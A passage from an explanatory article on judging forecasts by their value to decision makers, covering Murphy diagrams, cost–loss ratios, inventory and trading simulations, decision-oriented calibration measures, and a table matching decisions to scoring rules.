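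*Forecast verification* suggests that deliberately over-forecasting an event can be justified when missing it is very costly, as with fog at airports. It suggests judging such forecasts by the hit rate, the share of events that the forecaster warned about. But a forecaster can raise the hit rate just by warning more often. With a probability forecast, the forecaster doesn't have to exaggerate, because an airport that stands to lose a great deal can act at a 5% chance of fog while a taxi firm waits for 50%.

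### Murphy diagrams and forecasters who are better for everyone

The builder's table is a rough version of a Murphy diagram, which Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named after the meteorologist who drew similar charts in the 1970s. The horizontal axis is the cost–loss ratio $\theta=C/L$. The vertical axis is the average regret, which is the user's expense minus that of someone who always knew what would happen. Measured in units of $L$, the regret on one day is

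- $\theta$ if the user paid for protection and the event didn't happen,
- $1-\theta$ if the user went without and the event did happen,
- zero otherwise.

Under some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these regrets over $\theta$. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, so it is twice the area under the curve. For the original rain forecasts that area is 0.125, which gives the Brier score of 0.25 calculated earlier. The log score uses the weight $1/\big(\theta(1-\theta)\big)$, which is about 25 times as large at a ratio of 1% as at 50%. Compared with the Brier score, it therefore gives more weight to users whose protection costs either very little or nearly as much as the loss.

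If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and under every proper score. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. The recalibrated rain forecasts dominate both the original forecasts and the constant 40%. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the user, so no single score can rank them correctly for everyone.

The same approach works for a percentile of a numerical forecast. Suppose someone can stake $2 on tomorrow's wind exceeding some threshold and will receive $10 if it does. The bet is worth taking when the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 20%, which is when the 80th percentile of the forecast is above the threshold. Plotting the regret from such bets against the threshold gives a Murphy diagram for the 80th percentile. A forecaster whose curve is lower at every threshold is better under every score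 that suits that percentile, including the average cost in the café example.

Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that if two forecasters each issue the correct distribution given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one dominates. Real forecasters rarely meet those conditions. In an artificial dataset of ten people forecasting 21 events, one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs.

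Ehm and colleagues also drew the diagrams for real forecasts:

- For US inflation from 1982 to 2014, the curves for a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers crossed. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' forecasts were closer during the high inflation before 1992. The differences were within the margin of error at every threshold.
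- For US recessions, the professionals had lower regret than a statistical model at every cost–loss ratio when forecasting the current quarter. The advantage was statistically clear only at small ratios. The professionals also had news from within the quarter, which the model did not use.
- For wind speed at a wind farm two hours ahead, two methods' 90th percentiles were above the actual wind on 89.7% and 90.9% of 5,136 hours. The first method's percentile was lower on average, at 9.2 m/s against 9.7 m/s, and the diagram favoured it.

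Milanesi and colleagues plot interval width against overshoot, with a curve for each forecaster as its intervals widen. One forecaster dominates another if its curve is lower everywhere, which makes it better however a user weighs narrow intervals against misses.

### Do better scores lead to better decisions?

A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but has almost no value. *Forecast verification* contrasts it with a model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That model would score badly on most measures, yet it could help a meteorologist decide whether to issue a public forecast of storms. Researchers have simulated the decisions that forecasts would support to test how far scores diverge from value.

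Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, simulated a trader with a battery in the German electricity market. The trader buys power in the hour with the lowest forecast median price and sells it in the hour with the highest. Two outer percentiles of the forecast set the highest price the trader will pay and the lowest the trader will accept. A 50% setting uses the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a 90% setting uses the 5th and 95th.

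Nitka and Weron combined forecasts from several models, either with equal weights or with the weights that had given the lowest CRPS in the past. Over 554 days in 2019 and 2020, one of the CRPS-weighted combinations had a significantly better CRPS than every competitor. The table compares its profits with those of the same models weighted equally.

| Setting | Profit with CRPS weights (€) | Profit with equal weights (€) |
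|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11,924 | 12,210 |
| 60% | 12,138 | 12,225 |
| 70% | 11,995 | 12,115 |
| 80% | 11,931 | 11,922 |
| 90% | 10,911 | 10,409 |

Equal weights earned up to 2.4% more at the first three settings, and CRPS weights earned 4.8% more at the last. A trader with perfect foresight would have made €13,587. Nitka and Weron suggest that equal weights earned more because they were better at the lowest few percentiles, which mattered when prices fell early in the pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking changed only at the lowest three percentiles and the trader's limits never go below the 5th. Nitka and Weron also tested the CRPS differences for significance but not the profit differences, which are small enough to be luck.

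The CRPS was more useful for larger differences. Combinations of models that allowed for skewed and heavy-tailed prices had a better CRPS than combinations of bell-curve models, and they also earned more on average.

#### Stocking shops

*Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the café's decision for 28,903 Walmart item–store pairs from the M5 dataset. The researchers combined four forecasting methods, using the 56 days before the test period to choose the weights, and then simulated 28 days of stocking. They set each day's stock at the percentile that the costs imply. They scored the forecasts with the CRPS adapted to whole numbers, and lower is better for both score and cost.

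| Forecast | Score | Cost, shortage 4 times surplus | Cost, 9 times | Cost, 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson model alone | 1.129 | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 |
| Equal weights | 1.186 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 |
| Weights chosen for cost | 1.195, 1.668, 1.751 | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 |
| Weights chosen for score, surplus and shortage together | 1.143, 1.126, 1.123 | 65.8 | 92.5 | 121.9 |

(The last two rows have three scores because the weights change with the costs.)

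The Poisson model had the best score of the four individual methods, and it gave the lowest cost of any forecast in the table when a shortage cost four times as much as a surplus. When a shortage cost 19 times as much, combining the methods with equal weights cost the retailer 3.6% less than using the Poisson model, although the score was 5% worse. As in the café, the overall score is a worse guide when the costs are more lopsided. Choosing the weights for cost alone gave the lowest cost at 19 to 1, but the score was 55% worse than the Poisson model's, so those forecasts would serve other users badly. Weights chosen for all three aims cost only 0.2% more than that minimum and gave the best score of any forecast.

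Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Forecasting Models by Multi-Echelon Inventory Cost*, used a smaller part of the same data, one food department in California. They ordered the amount in each model's central forecast, regardless of the costs of shortage and surplus. The model with the lowest MAE, a recurrent neural network, was the cheapest when a shortage cost twice as much as a surplus. When a shortage cost five or ten times as much, a convolutional network with a 4% higher MAE was cheaper than the recurrent one. The published costs imply that the two models would cost the same if a shortage cost 3.5 times as much as a surplus.

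The convolutional network won because its forecasts left the shops short less often, not because they contained more information about demand. When a unit short costs ten times as much as a unit left over, the best order is the 91st percentile of the forecast. Orders set at the central forecast met only 53–63% of demand across all seven models, so this comparison mostly rewards forecasts that happen to be too high.

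#### Spare parts

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) found that accuracy and usefulness conflicted when they compared 38 methods for forecasting demand for spare parts at a logistics company. Customers order several parts at once, and the company's contract counts an order as a success only if every part is in stock. The researchers replayed 20,330 real orders, setting the stock of each part from the forecast demand plus a safety margin.

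The more accurate methods generally filled fewer orders. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of orders filled was −0.56 (95% range −0.78 to −0.26). A weighted moving average had the smallest errors and filled 56% of orders. Croston's method, a classic technique for irregular demand, had errors about four times as large but filled 86%.

Most of the spare parts sell rarely, and 70% of the monthly records are zeros, so a forecast near zero is accurate in most months but leaves the shelf empty when an order comes. Croston's method over-forecasts in quiet months, and the excess works as hidden safety stock. It gave better service than the moving average but needed about 50% more inventory. The correlation between accuracy and a simpler measure of service for individual items was −0.58 on the spare parts and +0.36 on the M5 data, where zeros were rare in the test period.

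Some of this may be due to the stocking rule rather than the accuracy measure. When Chin and colleagues chose the most economical safety margin for each method, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. But even with the largest margin they tried, the moving average filled at most 63% of orders, while the over-forecasting methods reached 97–98%. The rule takes both the central forecast and the spread from the method, and the margin multiplies the spread, so a larger margin may not help enough when the spread is poorly estimated.

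Under the contract, the right percentile for one part also depends on what customers order with it, which no score for single parts takes into account. If an order contains five parts and each is independently in stock 90% of the time, the company fills only 59% of such orders. To fill 90%, it needs each part in stock about 98% of the time.

Two other projects address the gap between accuracy and usefulness. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) simulates spare-parts demand and costs, and finds that the statistically best models don't necessarily give the lowest total cost. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) describes a financial markets contest, the first in its series to reward participants' decisions as well as their forecasts.

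These studies all evaluate simulated decisions, and several use stocking rules that don't take the right percentile from the forecast. They support scoring the decision itself when its costs are known, but they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

### Calibration measures for decision makers

Some theorists have defined calibration error by the harm it does to users. Their work mostly concerns yes-or-no events and users who trust the forecast, meaning they take whatever action would be best if the stated probability were right.

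Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, compare a forecaster with one who gives the overall frequency of the event every time. Let $p_t$ be the forecast on day $t$, $x_t$ the outcome (1 or 0), $\beta$ the frequency of the event over all $T$ days, and $\ell$ a proper score. The U-calibration error is

$$\max_{\ell}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(p_t,x_t)-\ell(\beta,x_t)\big],$$

where the maximum is over all proper scores with values between −1 and 1. If this grows more slowly than the number of days, no user with bounded gains and losses does noticeably worse on average by trusting the forecasts than by always acting on the long-run frequency. Conversely, if it doesn't, some user does. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that doing well on a single score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee this for all users.

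They give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error grows only as $\sqrt T$, even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern. No method can guarantee such slow growth for ordinary calibration error. But the guarantee is modest, because climatology also has a U-calibration error of zero. So does a forecaster who says 25% on every dry day and 75% on every wet day. Every user does at least as well with that forecaster as with a constant 50%. But a builder who covers the site whenever the probability is above 10% would cover it every day, though half the days are dry.

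Hu and Wu (2024) propose a stricter test in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user, facing any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, could gain per day on average by replacing each stated probability with how often the event actually happened on days with that forecast. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

Their example shows how this differs from the usual expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% on the others, when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the probabilities would not change the choice. A user with a cost–loss ratio just below 0.4 does lose,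 because they pay for protection on the 40% days, when going without would cost half as much on average. This wastes about $0.1L$ a day, averaged over all days.

Hu and Wu prove that the decision loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. An ECE of 0.02 therefore guarantees that no user loses more than 4% of the range of their payoffs through miscalibration, and the largest such loss may be as low as 0.04%. They also give a forecasting method whose expected decision loss shrinks in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt T$, whatever the outcomes. No method can make the ECE shrink faster than $T^{-0.472}$ in the worst case.

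The advantage over the ECE is theoretical for now. If we ignore the constants in both formulas, $\log T/\sqrt T$ falls below $T^{-0.472}$ only when $T$ exceeds about $10^{81}$. The more practical contribution is the definition, which separates calibration errors that change someone's decision from those that don't.

*Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) points out that Hu and Wu's result doesn't cover the log score, whose penalties have no upper bound, and gives a method that does. For outcomes with many dimensions, *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that the number of forecasts needed for ordinary calibration can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Like the calibration area, the decision loss is zero for a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency, so it can't replace a proper score.

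### Choosing the measure

Gneiting argued in 2011 that whoever requests a single-valued forecast should tell the forecaster in advance either the score or the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean. Patton later argued that users should specify the exact score, because scores suited to the same feature can rank real forecasters differently. Ehm and colleagues agree with Patton when forecasters receive a reward, but note that many forecasters have users whose costs are unknown. For those cases, they propose Murphy diagrams.

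A user who does know the decision can choose between forecasters in five steps.

1. Name the decision and the feature of the distribution that it uses. For the café, that is the 90th percentile of tomorrow's demand.
2. Pick the score that matches the feature, before looking at any results. For the café, it is the average cost of shortages and surpluses when the order is the 90th percentile.
3. Recalibrate all the candidates in the same way, using only past data. For A, that raises the café's order from 0.38 to about 1.28 litres above the central forecast. A user who can't recalibrate should compare the forecasts as issued.
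4. Report an accuracy measure, a proper score and a calibration diagnostic together. Schlegel (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules*, a guide to forecasting in energy markets, likewise recommends pairing the CRPS with a PIT histogram.
5. Test whether the difference could be chance. The Diebold–Mariano test works on the daily differences in cost, and someone comparing several shops or lead times at once can use the confidence bands of Pohle and colleagues.

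With the forecasts as issued, B is cheaper for the café by $0.080 a day. After recalibration, A is cheaper by $0.018 a day, a much smaller gap that would take far more days to confirm. A café that already uses B and has only a month of records has little reason to switch.

| Decision | Feature it uses | Score that should decide | Calibration check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan around one number, when a miss costs the same per unit in either direction | Median | MAE | Share of outcomes below the median |
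| Plan around one number, when costs grow with the square of the miss | Mean | RMSE | Bias |
| Buy something at a fixed price whose future value is uncertain, with no taxes | Mean | Average profit or loss at that price | Bias |
| Send one crew to whichever site looks worst, when only the order matters | Ranking of the central forecasts | Rank correlation | None needed |
| Set stock, staffing or reserves with known, unequal costs | The percentile $b/(b+h)$ | Average cost at that percentile | Share of outcomes below that percentile |
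| Protect against an event with a known cost–loss ratio | Whether its probability exceeds $C/L$ | Average expense at that ratio | Frequency of the event when forecasts are near the ratio |
| Publish event probabilities for unknown users | Probability of the event | Brier score, with a Murphy diagram | Calibration curve or decision loss |
| Publish a numerical forecast for unknown users | Whole distribution | CRPS | PIT histogram or calibration area |
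| Prepare for extremes | Upper or lower tail | Threshold-weighted CRPS, or the log score if overconfidence would be ruinous | Frequency of extremes against their forecast probability |
| Fill orders that need several items at once | Joint distribution of all the items | Simulated cost of the whole decision | Share of complete orders, forecast against actual |

For the last row, people who can't simulate the decision often use the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities at once. Schlegel warns that it responds only weakly to errors in how the quantities move together. The variogram score, which compares the forecast and actual differences between pairs of quantities, is more sensitive to such errors.

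In the first four rows, only the central forecast matters, so a better-stated spread doesn't help the user. Accuracy is also enough in one case the table doesn't list, where each candidate's errors follow a bell curve, its uncertainty is the same every day, and the user recalibrates it. The forecaster with the smallest RMSE then has the lowest cost at every percentile. At the weather station, that forecaster is C, whose uncorrected forecasts were 1.5 °C too warm.
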